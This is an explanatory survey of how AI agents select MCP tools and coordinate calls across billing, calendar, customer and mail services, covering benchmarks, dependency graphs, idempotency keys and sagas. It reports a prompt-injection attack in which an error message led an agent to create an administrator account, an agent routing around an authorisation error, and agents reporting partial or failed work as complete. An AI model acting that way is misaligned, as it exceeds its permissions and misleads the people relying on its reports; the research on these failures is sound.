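Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 79% of tasks, Claude Opus 4 on 71% and GPT-5 on 53%. The other nine models scored between 31% and 48%. Mo and colleagues link success to active use of the catalogue. Sonnet 4 averaged 3.0 searches and 2.7 tools per task, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which succeeded on 41%, averaged 1.4 searches and 1.0 tools. But GPT-5 searched almost as often as Sonnet 4, so frequent searching alone isn't enough.

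Human reviewers attributed nearly half of the failures to retrieval missing a suitable tool despite a reasonable query. They examined only the two Claude models, which failed 48 runs between them, so the share could be quite different for models that search less. Sonnet 4's success rate rose from 64% to 79% when each search returned five tools instead of one, but returning ten didn't raise it further. Apparently, when the right tool wasn't in the top five, it was seldom in the next five either.

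Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MCPVerse*, mainly tested the other method, listing. They wrote 250 tasks for a catalogue of 65 servers with 552 tools, whose definitions take up about 147,000 tokens. They ran the tasks with only the servers that each one needs, then with 32 servers (about 220 tools), and then with all 65. In a further test, the model described the servers it wanted and a search picked the five closest matches. These are the success rates, in per cent, for three of their 12 models:

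| Model | Needed servers only | 32 servers | All 65 servers | Five retrieved servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3 | 62.4 | 44.2 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 44.8 | 53.2 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.6 | 52.1 | Did not fit | 39.8 |

Claude's score fell 18 points and Qwen's fell about 22 when the number of servers rose from 32 to 65. Retrieval wasn't clearly better than the full list, since it raised Qwen's score by 8 points but lowered Claude's by 4.

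Qwen and a third model, GLM-4.5, did better with 32 servers than with only the ones they needed. Overlapping tools can help an agent recover from an error, which may explain the improvement. In one task, the intended tool required a true-or-false value in one field, but Claude supplied text, which caused an authorisation error. Claude gave up when it had only the needed servers, but with 32 it switched to a general tool for fetching data and finished the task. However, a company may not want an agent to work around every authorisation error.

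GPT-5 had the best score of all with only the needed servers, 68.1%, but fell to 23.4% with 32. Most of this drop probably has little to do with choosing among tools. GPT-5's interface accepted at most 128 tools, so Lei and colleagues had to paste the definitions into the prompt as ordinary text. When they did the same with Claude, its score fell from 62.4% to 15.1%.

Both benchmarks largely avoid the problem in the Notion run. Mo and colleagues excluded servers that need access keys, and Lei and colleagues wrote no tasks for services such as Gmail and Notion because the results are hard to check automatically. An agent can often get the same public fact from several servers, but this is much less likely with a company's own records.

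### Larger catalogues in 2026

Models from 2026 still do worse as catalogues grow, but the few available tests suggest a smaller drop at moderate sizes. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Luna 100 tasks from *MCP-Atlas* with a plain list of tools. It passed 61% with the original lists, which averaged 15 tools, 64% with 30 random tools added, and 54% with 50 added. With only 100 tasks, these changes could partly be due to chance, but the average share of each answer that was correct also fell, from 76% to 70% with 50 extra tools. Random tools are probably easy to dismiss, so adding 50 tools similar to the correct ones might lower scores more.

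*Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) tested a Qwen agent on ten tasks. With every tool listed, the agent completed nine of them whether the catalogue held 42 tools or 200. The larger list nearly doubled the tokens used per task, from about 87,000 to 164,000, and raised the median time from 5 seconds to 31. With 2,000 tools, the definitions no longer fit in the context and the agent couldn't run.

A catalogue of that size needs search, and search also gets worse as the catalogue grows. *ToolSearcher* (2026) measured how well a small model, Qwen3-4B, selected tools from libraries of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tools. Every method did worse with each increase in size. With plain retrieval, for example, F1 fell from 0.50 at 4,000 tools to 0.42 at 8,000. The best method at all three sizes used reinforcement learning to train the model to search.

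None of these tests of catalogue size used the strongest models available in late 2026, which may handle long lists better. A larger context window would fit more tools, but processing them would still take compute.

### What the remedies achieve

*Namespaces*, which attach a server's name to each of its tools, prevent name collisions by design, but they do little to help an agent choose between duplicate or look-alike tools. The tools in the Notion run, for example, already had prefixes.

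Offering an agent fewer tools helps most when the list is very long. In MCPVerse, Claude gained 18 points when the list shrank from 552 tools to about 220, but gained nothing more when it shrank to tools from only the servers each task needed. Microsoft cites OpenAI's advice to aim for fewer than 20 tools at a time, which OpenAI calls a soft suggestion. For the renewal, a company could offer only the tools for customers, billing, meetings and mail, but that would remove alternatives the agent might need when a tool fails.

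Another option is to group the tools by function. Tang and colleagues let the model start from broad categories, keep the branches that looked relevant and choose tools from those. GPT-5.6-Luna then passed 70% of tasks with the original tools, compared with 61% when it chose from a plain list. With 30 extra tools, both methods scored 64%, and with 50 extra, grouping scored 66% and the plain list 54%. With the original tools, grouping improved three other models' scores by 1 to 8 points. ETOM, however, found that a search that picks servers first did worse than a flat search. The results may differ because functional groups bring together similar tools from different servers, and the model can keep several branches open.

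Better tool descriptions can help both the model and the search. Microsoft reports that Anthropic used an agent to test tools and rewrite the descriptions of faulty ones, which cut the time to complete tasks by 40%. But longer descriptions use more tokens, and *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* cites evidence of a trade-off between performance and cost.

A system can also plan for failed searches. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, retrieval from 2,000 tools found only 44% of the ones needed, and one design that relied on it completed four of the ten tasks, averaging 223 seconds per task. Another version added a limited fallback. If the search missed, the agent wrote a program that could call any tool in the catalogue, and could then make at most two ordinary calls. This version completed nine tasks and averaged 16 seconds. But an agent that wrote programs from the start, without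 retrieval, also completed nine and took 6 seconds.

To choose between look-alike tools, an agent needs to know where the company keeps its data, which a shorter list or a clearer name doesn't show. The company could add a line to the host's instructions, such as "customer discounts are in the sales notes", or instruct the agent to try every plausible source before reporting that something is missing. These studies don't test either measure, but the second would probably have been enough in the Notion run, because the reference solution found the right database by searching Notion once for "advertising".

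## Passing results from one service to the next

After choosing its tools, an agent must pass each result to the call that needs it, unchanged and before it goes out of date. None of the services can check this, because each handles only its own calls.

### The plan as a graph

*GAP* (2025), a planning method for agents, represents a plan as a *directed acyclic graph*:

G = (V, E)

V is the set of steps and E is the set of arrows between them. An arrow from step A to step B means that B depends on A's output. "Acyclic" means that no chain of arrows leads back to its start, because a step can't wait for itself. For the Marlow renewal, the graph is:

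- V = {record, invoice, booking, email}
- E = {record → invoice, record → booking, record → email, invoice → email, booking → email}

Two steps can run in parallel if no path of arrows leads from one to the other. An agent can find such steps by giving each step a level one higher than the highest level among the steps it depends on. The record is at level 1, the invoice and the booking are at level 2, and the email is at level 3, so the renewal needs three rounds of calls instead of four. The saving grows with the number of customers, since ten separate renewals contain 40 calls but still fit into three rounds.

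Agents seldom make calls in parallel. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 104 questions about data spread over several databases. Each agent made parallel calls in fewer than 10% of its turns, even though much of the work was looking up what the databases contained, which the agent could have done for all of them at once. But sequential calls are sometimes better. For example, an agent that books the call before creating the invoice has nothing to undo in the billing system if the booking fails.

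*OrchDAG* (2025) writes a plan as a list of calls, in which a reference such as `$2.invoice_number` stands for a value that call 2 will return. In a simplified version of that notation, the renewal looks like this:

```text
1 get_customer    name: "Marlow Printing"
2 create_invoice  account_id: $1.billing_account
                  amount: $1.renewal_price
                  due_date: 2027-01-15
                  needs: 1
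3 create_event    attendee: $1.contact_email
                  start: 2026-12-15 10:00
                  needs: 1
4 send_email      to: $1.contact_email
                  body: "Invoice $2.invoice_number, call at $3.start"
                  needs: 1, 2, 3
```

### Data, effects and time

The references show which steps need data from earlier ones, but they can miss that the email must wait until the booking is made. If the model writes "Tuesday at ten" in the email instead of `$3.start`, only the entry `needs: 3` makes the software wait for the calendar booking. *HyperAgent* (2026) therefore includes both kinds of dependency in its graphs.

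A dependency on time is harder to write down. Suppose the agent reads a price of 4800 at 9:00, the sales team raises it to 5100 at 9:10, and the agent creates the invoice at 9:30. The billing system receives the number the agent read, which is now out of date. To prevent this, the plan needs a condition on the arrow, such as "the price is the same as when call 1 read it", and a step that checks it.

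In *ParaAgent* (2026), language models judged pairs of tools from a set of 50,011 to map their dependencies in advance, and accepted 147,503 links. Only 29% of the links were *hard*, meaning that one tool requires a value or state that the other produces. The rest were *soft*, meaning that the order can vary with the task. The models' judgements may contain many errors, but they suggest that an agent has to work out much of the graph afresh for each request.

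### Mismatched identifiers and formats

The arrow from the record to the invoice works only if the customer database holds an account number that the billing system accepts. Otherwise, the agent has to match the two records some other way. *Generating a Consistent Enterprise* (2026) describes simulated business data for testing, in which some records are joined by email address. Matching by email works for Marlow only if the sales contact and the billing contact share an address.

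Ma and colleagues' test suggests that agents can now easily match identifiers across databases if the difference in format is consistent, but not if it varies from row to row. In their data on books, an identifier is `bid_123` in one database and `bref_123` in the other. All three agents answered 93% of the questions in that set correctly. In data on US government spending, the researchers altered the award numbers row by row, adding varied prefixes and swapping characters such as 0 and O. The agents scored between 34% and 50% on those questions. The spending questions had other complications too, so the identifiers explain only part of the gap.

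A bad match can also go unnoticed, because a search with the wrong identifier often returns fewer rows instead of an error. When Ma and colleagues removed a hint about the altered award numbers, the agents never discovered the alterations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about 39 calls per attempt instead of 54 and gave wrong answers.

*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) proposes a registry that maps one reference for each customer to the right identifier in every system. If the user's request matches several customers, the software asks which one the user means before it runs any query. Interrupting the user is probably worthwhile for a renewal that will send someone a bill.

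Inconsistent formats cause similar problems. In the spending data, the same amount could appear as `1500000`, `$1,500,000`, `1.5M` or words. In a set of questions about patents, no agent answered any question correctly. The agents extracted dates with fixed text patterns, which missed forms such as "March the 18th, 2019". A schema wouldn't catch 1.5 in place of 1,500,000, or an April date misread as March.

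An agent can also copy the digits of a time correctly but lose the time zone. If the calendar returns `2026-12-15T10:00Z`, the Z means Coordinated Universal Time, so the time in New York is 5 a.m. An email offering a New York customer a call "at ten" would be five hours off.

Measured examples of time-zone errors are hard to find. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents that operate business applications through a browser, describes a wrong date but doesn't give its cause. Claude Opus 4.6 dated a bill 19 March instead of 20 March, noticed the mistake and opened the bill to correct it. The correction failed, but the agent never checked it. Its closing summary gave the intended date, 20 March, while the accounting system still had the wrong one.

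### Rules that no schema states

Some services work properly only if the agent makes calls in a certain order. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) lists such rules for a hotel-booking server. An agent shouldn't mix rates from different searches, and before booking it should check that the rate is still available and belongs to the chosen hotel. The input schema can require a rate identifier, but it can't specify which search the identifier must come from.

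Shi and colleagues describe a failure caused by another unstated rule, this one about filling in a form. Agents had to record a client called Arcturus Digital in an accounting application and create invoices for it. The task also named a contact, Elena Vasquez. If a user enters a personal name as well as a company name, the application creates an individual customer. Claude Opus 4.6 entered both, so the application created a customer called Elena Vasquez, and the agent attached two invoices and a payment to that customer.

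The balance report then showed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected $55,000, which the agent took as confirmation. The test looked for a customer called Arcturus Digital and found none. That check was worth one point of 33, but four later checks depended on it, so the agent lost ten points for the mistake. Six of the nine models failed to create the company customer. Three created the wrong kind of customer, and the other three didn't get as far as creating one.

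An automatic renewal that looks customers up by company name would miss the invoices, as the test did, though a human accountant might have found them under the contact's name.

### Values that change after the agent reads them

A price or a free calendar slot can change after an agent reads it but before the agent acts on it. Security engineers call this fault *time of check to time of use*. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for it in 66 tasks that involve banking, travel, Slack and office tools. They found that it could occur in 56 of them, because a later call assumes that something an earlier call read hasn't changed.

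With GPT-4o, an average of 1.7 seconds passed between two such calls in the Slack tasks. Whether a gap matters depends on how often the value changes. If changes come at random at an average rate λ, the chance of at least one during a gap of length Δ is:

P(change) = 1 − e^(−λΔ)

Suppose a free slot in a busy calendar lasts an hour on average before somebody takes it. The chance of losing it is about 0.05% within 1.7 seconds, but 39% if the agent waits half an hour for a manager to approve the invoice. For ordinary business tasks, long pauses therefore matter far more than the model's processing time. An attacker who can choose when to change the value might still exploit a gap of a second or two.

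Lilienthal and Hong cut the gap between paired calls to 0.07 seconds by fusing each pair into one tool, so the model didn't have to read the first result before the next call. A fused tool that spans two independent services shortens the gap but can't close it, because the billing system can't stop a salesperson from editing the customer database between the calls.

Rereading the value isn't always enough either. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) describes 30 exploratory runs in which several agents shared a workflow and a requirement changed partway through. In 15 of the runs, the agent carrying out the plan had received the change but still followed the old plan, and so took the wrong action. In another ten, it acted correctly even though the plan was out of date. An agent that learns of Marlow's new price must also correct whatever it derived from the old one, such as a draft email that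 quotes 4800.

Checking everything again would be wasteful. *CoAgent* (2026) argues that most changes to material an agent has read don't affect its plan. It therefore finds two standard database methods a poor fit for agents. One locks data while someone is using it, and the other makes an agent start again if anything it read has changed. But agents aren't very good at judging what to check. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) compared their choices with human annotators' choices. Agents sometimes relied on outdated results and sometimes repeated calls for information unlikely to have changed, even when told how much time had passed. For the renewal, a fixed rule may work better, such as rereading the price just before creating the invoice but not rechecking the company's name.

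### Carrying results through the model

When an agent works call by call, results travel through the model's context, where a value can get lost or altered.

Long results are one reason an agent can fail to pass a detail from one service to the next. In Ma and colleagues' tests, software moved any result longer than 10,000 characters to a file, which the agent had to open to read the rest. In MCP-Bench, a model summarizes each round's results before the next round, and the summary can omit a detail such as an invoice number.

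The model can also copy a value incorrectly. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) includes a transcript in which an agent changes a flight booking. The booking system returned a price of $161, but the agent told the customer $131 and used the wrong figure again when explaining the new total. This single case doesn't show how often such errors happen. Anthropic warns that they may be more likely when a model copies large documents or complicated data.

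### Carrying results in a program

In *code execution*, the model writes a program that makes the calls, and software runs it in a *sandbox*, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the computer. For the renewal, the program might be:

```python
record = crm.get_customer(name="Marlow Printing")
invoice = billing.create_invoice(
    account_id=record["billing_account"],
    amount=record["renewal_price"],
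    due_date="2027-01-15")
call = calendar.create_event(
    attendee=record["contact_email"],
    start="2026-12-15T10:00-05:00")
mail.send_email(
    to=record["contact_email"],
    subject="Your renewal",
    body=f"Invoice {invoice['number']}, call at {call['start']}")
```

The program copies the invoice number straight from the billing system's reply into the email, so the model can't miscopy it. If the calendar rejects the booking and this raises an error, the program stops before sending the email. The invoice already exists by then, and the program has no instructions for undoing it.

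The model has to write `invoice['number']` before it has seen an invoice. If the billing system calls that field `invoice_id`, the program fails. *Beyond Plain MCP* measured how much this matters, using 119 tasks on 12 simulated servers, including a customer database, billing and a calendar. The model's instructions either described what each tool returns or left that out. These are the results for three small open models:

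| Model | Success, call by call | Success, code | Success, code without descriptions of results | Tokens per task, call by call | Tokens per task, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

Code used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than separate calls, depending on the model, and completed more tasks. Without descriptions of how the results were structured, Gemma and Nemotron did worse with code than with separate calls. MCP lets a server declare the structure of its results, but not every server does. With code, the median task took about a second less for Qwen and Nemotron and slightly longer for Gemma. The simulated tools answered instantly, so times on real services could differ considerably.

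In an example Anthropic published in November 2025, code execution cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000. Most of that saving seems to come from loading only the tool definitions a task needs, not from how results pass between services. Anthropic also describes a program that filters a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows and shows the model five of them. The host can keep email addresses private by replacing them with placeholders before the model sees them and restoring the real addresses in the next call. A company that uses this approach has to run and monitor a secure sandbox, which separate tool calls don't require.

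### The comparison on MCP-Bench

*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on real MCP servers, using 10 of the 28 in MCP-Bench. Twenty of the tasks use one server, ten use two and four use three. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini each attempted the tasks with both methods, and three judge models graded the results.

Code execution used fewer tokens with every model, and the reduction grew with the number of servers. An agent working call by call often needed dozens of turns, while a program usually finished in one. Code execution was also faster on average, but it had more unusually slow runs, mainly because the agent spent longer searching for tools. The paper plots these reductions but gives no overall figures.

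Code and call-by-call work produced results of about the same quality on tasks with one or two servers. Code did worse on some of the three-server tasks, typically because the program lacked a branch for a situation the model hadn't foreseen. An agent working call by call could notice the situation and adapt. With only four such tasks, the result is weak, but the explanation is plausible.

Code may also do worse than separate calls because of the model writing it. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods for 14 models. Code did as well or better for 11, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored 27 and 20 points lower with code because they often wrote line breaks incorrectly and their programs didn't run. Newer models mostly avoided this error. The tools returned no real data, so the test shows whether models can write the calls but not whether results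 arrive intact.

Felendler and colleagues also tested four attacks with a malicious database server and report that two worked against both methods and two only against code execution. In one of the attacks that worked only against code execution, a tool returned an error message that contained an order to create an administrator account. The agent read the message to repair its program, and the new program created the account. The sandbox didn't prevent this because the program used only tools it was allowed to call. *Beyond Plain MCP* found no such disadvantage for code execution in a small test, where attacks succeeded in 15% of runs with separate calls and 9% with code, a difference that could be chance. It isn't clear yet which method is safer overall.

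### Which plans suit which method

Code suits plans whose steps the model can specify before it sees any results. Felendler and colleagues found that code saved the most effort on long chains and on plans where one result leads to many similar calls. In a test by Patel and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave out calls when it had to make about 70 at once, but when it used code, it made all 100 calls. A company that wants to send the same reminder to 100 customers should probably use code.

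Working call by call is better when the next step depends on judging what the agent has just read. Felendler and colleagues cite deciding which search results are relevant and summarising Reddit discussions as examples. A program can test whether a price exceeds 5000, but it can't easily decide whether a customer's complaint is serious enough to delay a renewal.

The renewal program above has this weakness. Like a fixed workflow, it would bill Marlow despite the note about purchase order numbers, because it doesn't print the record and so the note never reaches the model. The agent can avoid this by reading the record in a separate call and deciding whether to go ahead, then running a program that checks the price again, creates the invoice, books the call and sends the email.

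## When only some of the services have been changed

Suppose the agent creates Marlow's invoice, but its request to the calendar service then fails. Marlow now has an invoice but no scheduled call and no email. The invoice is valid, so nothing in the billing system shows that the renewal is incomplete.

### What a single database can do

If one database held both the invoices and the meetings, the software could make the two changes in a *transaction*, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. This property is called *atomicity*, and databases commonly achieve it with a log. The database first writes both planned changes to the same log, then adds a short record that marks the transaction as committed. This one record determines whether both changes take effect. If the power fails, the database checks the log when it restarts, completing the changes if the record reached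 the disk and undoing any unfinished ones if it did not.

Four independent services have four logs, so no single entry covers both the invoice and the booking. *Two-phase commit* can coordinate a change across several databases. A coordinator has each database prepare its changes and confirm that it can complete them, and tells them to commit only when all have confirmed. Until then, each database usually keeps the affected data locked. Few vendors are likely to let a customer's agent lock their data. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) also avoids the method for agents, because it adds coordination work and can leave agents blocked while an outcome is uncertain.

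*Engagements* (2013) describes the alternative, in which long-running business work consists of many ordinary transactions across independent systems. In the renewal, the invoice becomes permanent as soon as the billing system commits it, regardless of what happens in the calendar afterward.

### The calendar call times out

A clear rejection from the calendar at least tells the agent that there is no booking. A *timeout* tells it less, because it means only that no reply came before the software stopped waiting. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, lists the states that a timeout can hide. For a single booking, there are three. This is what the agent ends up with in each, if the calendar accepts overlapping events:

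| True state | Agent repeats the booking call | Agent reruns the whole plan | Agent stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calendar never made the booking | 1 invoice, 1 booking | 2 invoices, 1 booking | 1 invoice, no booking |
| The calendar made it, but the reply got lost | 1 invoice, 2 bookings | 2 invoices, 2 bookings | 1 invoice, 1 booking |
| The request is still on its way | 1 invoice, 2 bookings | 2 invoices, 2 bookings | 1 invoice, 1 booking, but later |

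Rerunning the plan creates a duplicate invoice in every row, because the billing call has already worked. An agent that wrote the renewal as one program can easily make this mistake by running it again from the top. If the billing call times out, even repeating that one call can bill Marlow twice.

The obvious precaution is to look in the calendar before trying again. That works in the first two states but can fail in the third, where the calendar is still empty when the agent looks. Li proves that no amount of checking solves this in general:

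1. Suppose the request never ran. The agent can then finish the task only by sending it again, so an agent that always finishes within some time *T* must resend within *T*.
2. Now suppose the original request is merely slow, and its effect becomes visible only after *T*. Until then, every check gives the same result as in the first case.
3. The agent therefore resends here too, and the calendar ends up with two bookings.

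The proof fails if the service guarantees a maximum delay, since the agent can wait that long and then check. Few services document one.

Li also measured how often agents create duplicates, using six simulated services, nine models and a ledger of every change. The agents had instructions to perform each action exactly once. The six strongest models duplicated the change in 0.5% of runs when only the reply got lost, but in 56% when the request was still on its way. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate in the second case, at 25%. These figures don't show how often duplicates occur in practice, because Li chose which faults to inject.

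Waiting helped when the delay was short and predictable. When slow requests always arrived after 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking produced exactly one change in 99% of runs. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour raised the figure to only 84%.

### Idempotency keys

An *idempotent* call has the same effect whether the agent makes it once or several times. Setting Marlow's status to "renewed" is idempotent, but creating an invoice normally isn't. A service can make it so by accepting an *idempotency key*, a unique label for one intended action:

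1. Before the first attempt, the agent or its host generates a key, such as `marlow-renewal-2027`.
2. The agent sends the key with the account, amount and due date.
3. The billing system creates the invoice and stores the key with it, in one transaction.
4. If no reply arrives, the agent sends the same call with the same key.
5. The billing system finds the key and returns INV-2291 instead of creating another invoice.

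This is safe in all three states. Even if the first request is still on its way, whichever copy arrives second has no effect.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) sets out the limits of idempotency keys. The repeated call must have the same content and arrive while the service still stores the key, which is 24 hours in the paper's test. An agent that waits over a weekend for a manager's approval could miss that window. Retrying with a new key does not prevent a duplicate of the original request, and neither does adding a key after a first attempt without one.

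In Li's test, only some services accepted keys at first. When every service did, agents attached a key in 98% of runs with a fault, and the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents repeated 432 calls with the original key while the first attempt was still in progress, and none of these calls created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent no key at first or had changed it for the retry, for example by adding `-retry1`.

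Keys also help when the agent sees no error. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and the agent then gets an ordinary success message. In this case, the strongest models' runs ended with a duplicate 74% of the time. Checking after errors can't help here, so only a key sent with the first request prevents the duplicate.

Having the host manage keys is probably safer than leaving them to the model. Liu and colleagues showed models a valid key alongside an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labeled the invalid key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time.

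A key prevents duplicates only if the service supports it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 business workflows in which a change succeeded but the reply got lost. With plain retries, 53% of runs produced a duplicate. Attaching keys to every change lowered this only to 45%, because just three of the 12 services supported them. Duplicates disappeared on those three, including a subscription renewal that plain retries had charged twice in 60% of runs. The study used two small Llama models, but a stronger model would not change which services support keys.

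MCP lets a server label a tool as idempotent, but the label is only a hint. Li proposes a standard key argument for every tool that isn't naturally idempotent.

### Compensation and sagas

Keys help an agent finish a plan, but some plans can't be finished. For example, the agent may find that the calendar has no free slot after it has already created the invoice. It then needs *compensation*, a later call that undoes or offsets an earlier one.

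Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) built a general method on this idea in *SAGAS*. Long database transactions held on to resources and delayed shorter ones, so they proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a *saga*. The database guarantees that either all the short transactions succeed or compensating transactions amend the partial result.

For the renewal, the saga pairs each change with its compensation:

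| Step | Change | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create the invoice (T₁) | Void the invoice (C₁) |
| 2 | Book the call (T₂) | Cancel the booking (C₂) |
| 3 | Send the email (T₃) | None |

If step *j* fails, the software compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

T₁, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁

If the calendar rejects the booking, the agent voids the invoice. If the mail server permanently rejects the email, the agent cancels the booking and then voids the invoice. The agent works in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For instance, if it had also taken a payment against the invoice, it would have to refund the payment before voiding the invoice.

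Compensation is weaker than undoing a database transaction. Other people can see the intermediate state, so a manager might include the invoice in a sales report before the agent voids it. The original action also still happened, which is why Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that the compensation is itself a call to a service. It needs permission and can time out too.

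A saga also depends on the agent knowing which steps succeeded, which it doesn't after a timeout. Suppose it finds the calendar empty, concludes that the booking failed and voids the invoice. If the delayed booking request then goes through, Marlow has a call about a renewal that the company has abandoned. Cancelling the booking before voiding the invoice doesn't help, because there is no booking to cancel yet. To recover safely, the agent needs support from the calendar service, such as keys, a status query that includes pending requests, or a limit on how long a request can be delayed. Zhu and colleagues argue that without such support, the agent may have to report the outcome as unknown and hand the task to a person.

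### Why the email belongs last

Nobody can unsend an email, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out. The agent can send a correction, but Marlow will have read both messages. The agent should therefore make every change that might fail before it sends the email. If the email then fails, the invoice and booking are still correct, and the agent can try sending it again later.

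In the renewal, the agent needs almost no extra planning to follow this order, because the email quotes the invoice number and the time of the call. Some other plans don't allow it, because a later step needs information from the reply to the email. For example, if Marlow requires a purchase order number on its invoices, the agent may have to email Marlow for one before it can create the invoice. The agent can limit the damage by promising nothing in that email, so that it stays true if the renewal fails.

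A plan may also have two steps that nobody can undo, such as a bank transfer and an email confirming it, and only one of them can go last. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) says that software sitting above the tools can't release such effects as a single unit when they go to different services. Here it makes sense to transfer the money first, since the company can send a confirmation late but can't retract a false one.

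Some steps only look reversible. The agent can void an invoice, but if the billing system has already emailed it, Marlow still has a copy. Calendars that send invitations automatically cause the same problem. If the billing system supports drafts, the agent can create a draft first and issue it once the booking is certain.

### Transaction systems for agents

Software that handles this for agents is still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that only 27 of the 435 works it classified had any rollback mechanism.

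SagaLLM (2025) applies sagas to groups of agents. It records each operation, its dependencies and its compensation, and separate agents check the results. In its main example, agents book flights, hotels and trains for a trip to Germany. If one booking fails, the system cancels the others and replans.

But Chang and Geng's experiments tested planning, not bookings with live services. In one, four models had to reschedule a Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. Claude 3.7's plan sent the host out while the turkey was in the oven, even though the instructions said someone had to stay home. SagaLLM addresses such errors by storing the constraints outside the model's context and giving them to small checking agents. This is evidence about tracking constraints, but it is little evidence of whether the system can cancel a real hotel room. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) also criticises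 SagaLLM for relying on a model to find the compensation for each operation, since the model might invent one.

Atomix takes a different approach and delays what it can't undo. A developer writes an *adapter* for each tool, which puts its effects into one of three main classes:

- Reversible effects, such as a hotel reservation, happen immediately. Atomix compensates for them if the plan fails.
- Bufferable effects, such as changes to local files, wait until the plan succeeds.
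- Irreversible effects, such as emails, also wait. The agent receives a message that the email is in the queue, and Atomix sends it only when the rest of the plan is settled.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix with GPT-4.1 on 30 simulated customer-service tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of failing. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leftover or duplicate effects. Six of the seven alternatives completed between 0% and 7%. The seventh, which restores a saved state and replays the work, did about as well, at 53%. In a separate test of 1,000 emails, Atomix correctly held back 500 and sent the other 500.

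These guarantees hold only if every call passes through Atomix and the adapters are correct. A developer might classify `create_invoice` as reversible without realising that the billing system emails the customer. Atomix would then create the invoice immediately, and the customer would get the email even if the plan failed. Other people can also see reversible changes before the plan succeeds, as in any saga.

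*Cordon* (2026) similarly holds back external effects until a whole task passes its checks, and rolls back local changes if the task fails them. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats an agent's entire run as a transaction that commits only if it meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system must roll back the run's effects or compensate for them. *Agent libOS* (2026) provides a weaker guarantee. It records whether each effect is reversible and keeps the evidence needed to sort out a failure, but leaves compensation to a separate operation that needs its own authorisation.

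Zhu and colleagues focus on what to do after a timeout. Their planner compares checking, waiting, retrying, compensating and asking a person, and rules out any action that could cause a new violation in a state that is still possible. In 58 pairs of simulated runs, two models completed 30 tasks with the planner's advice and 9 when they received only the evidence. However, in a separate test without language models, simpler rules completed as many tasks as the planner, 28 of 37. Clear advice may therefore matter more than elaborate planning. The planner received a list of every possible outcome and delay for each service, which a real agent would seldom have.

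### Half-finished work without an outage

Agents also leave services half changed when nothing has broken. Two benchmarks show how often they fail to finish realistic work across applications.

*The Tool Decathlon* (2025), or Toolathlon, sets long tasks across 32 applications with 604 tools. The best model at the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of them. The main difficulties were long contexts, errors in tool calls and a lack of robustness. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 59.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash at 56.5% and GPT-5.5 at 55.6%, according to LLM Stats' *Toolathlon* leaderboard. These overall scores don't show whether an agent wrote the wrong data, left something out or changed something it shouldn't have.

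*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) comes from Zapier, a company that connects business applications. Its tasks cover sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources, and are based on the kinds of workflow that Zapier's customers found hard to automate. They draw on 47 simulated applications with about 500 operations. The agent has one tool that searches for operations and another that runs them, and it can't ask questions. Automatic checks then examine the data left in the applications, and the agent passes only if every check succeeds.

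In one task, the agent must mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. The customer database lists two other companies with similar names. A spreadsheet gives both an old and a current tier for Meridian, and an email explains which team handles each tier. Three of the six checks require the agent to close the right deal, email the executives with the correct value in dollars, and alert support to an open case. The other three forbid emails to the wrong teams. An agent that reads the old tier emails the sales vice-president instead of the executives, and this single error counts as both a missing email and an unwanted one.

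In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score, 9.9%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 9.6% and GPT-5.4 at 7.6%. The scores were low partly by design, since Shepard and Salimans made tasks harder when models solved them too easily. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.5% but passed 97% of a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, so the individual calls weren't the main obstacle.

According to the failure analysis, agents failed because they gave up searching too early or assumed that data was in the customer database when it was in a spreadsheet. They also handled only some of the items in a list, such as 8 leads or 12 emails, and reported the whole list as done. In other cases, they paraphrased text they should have copied exactly.

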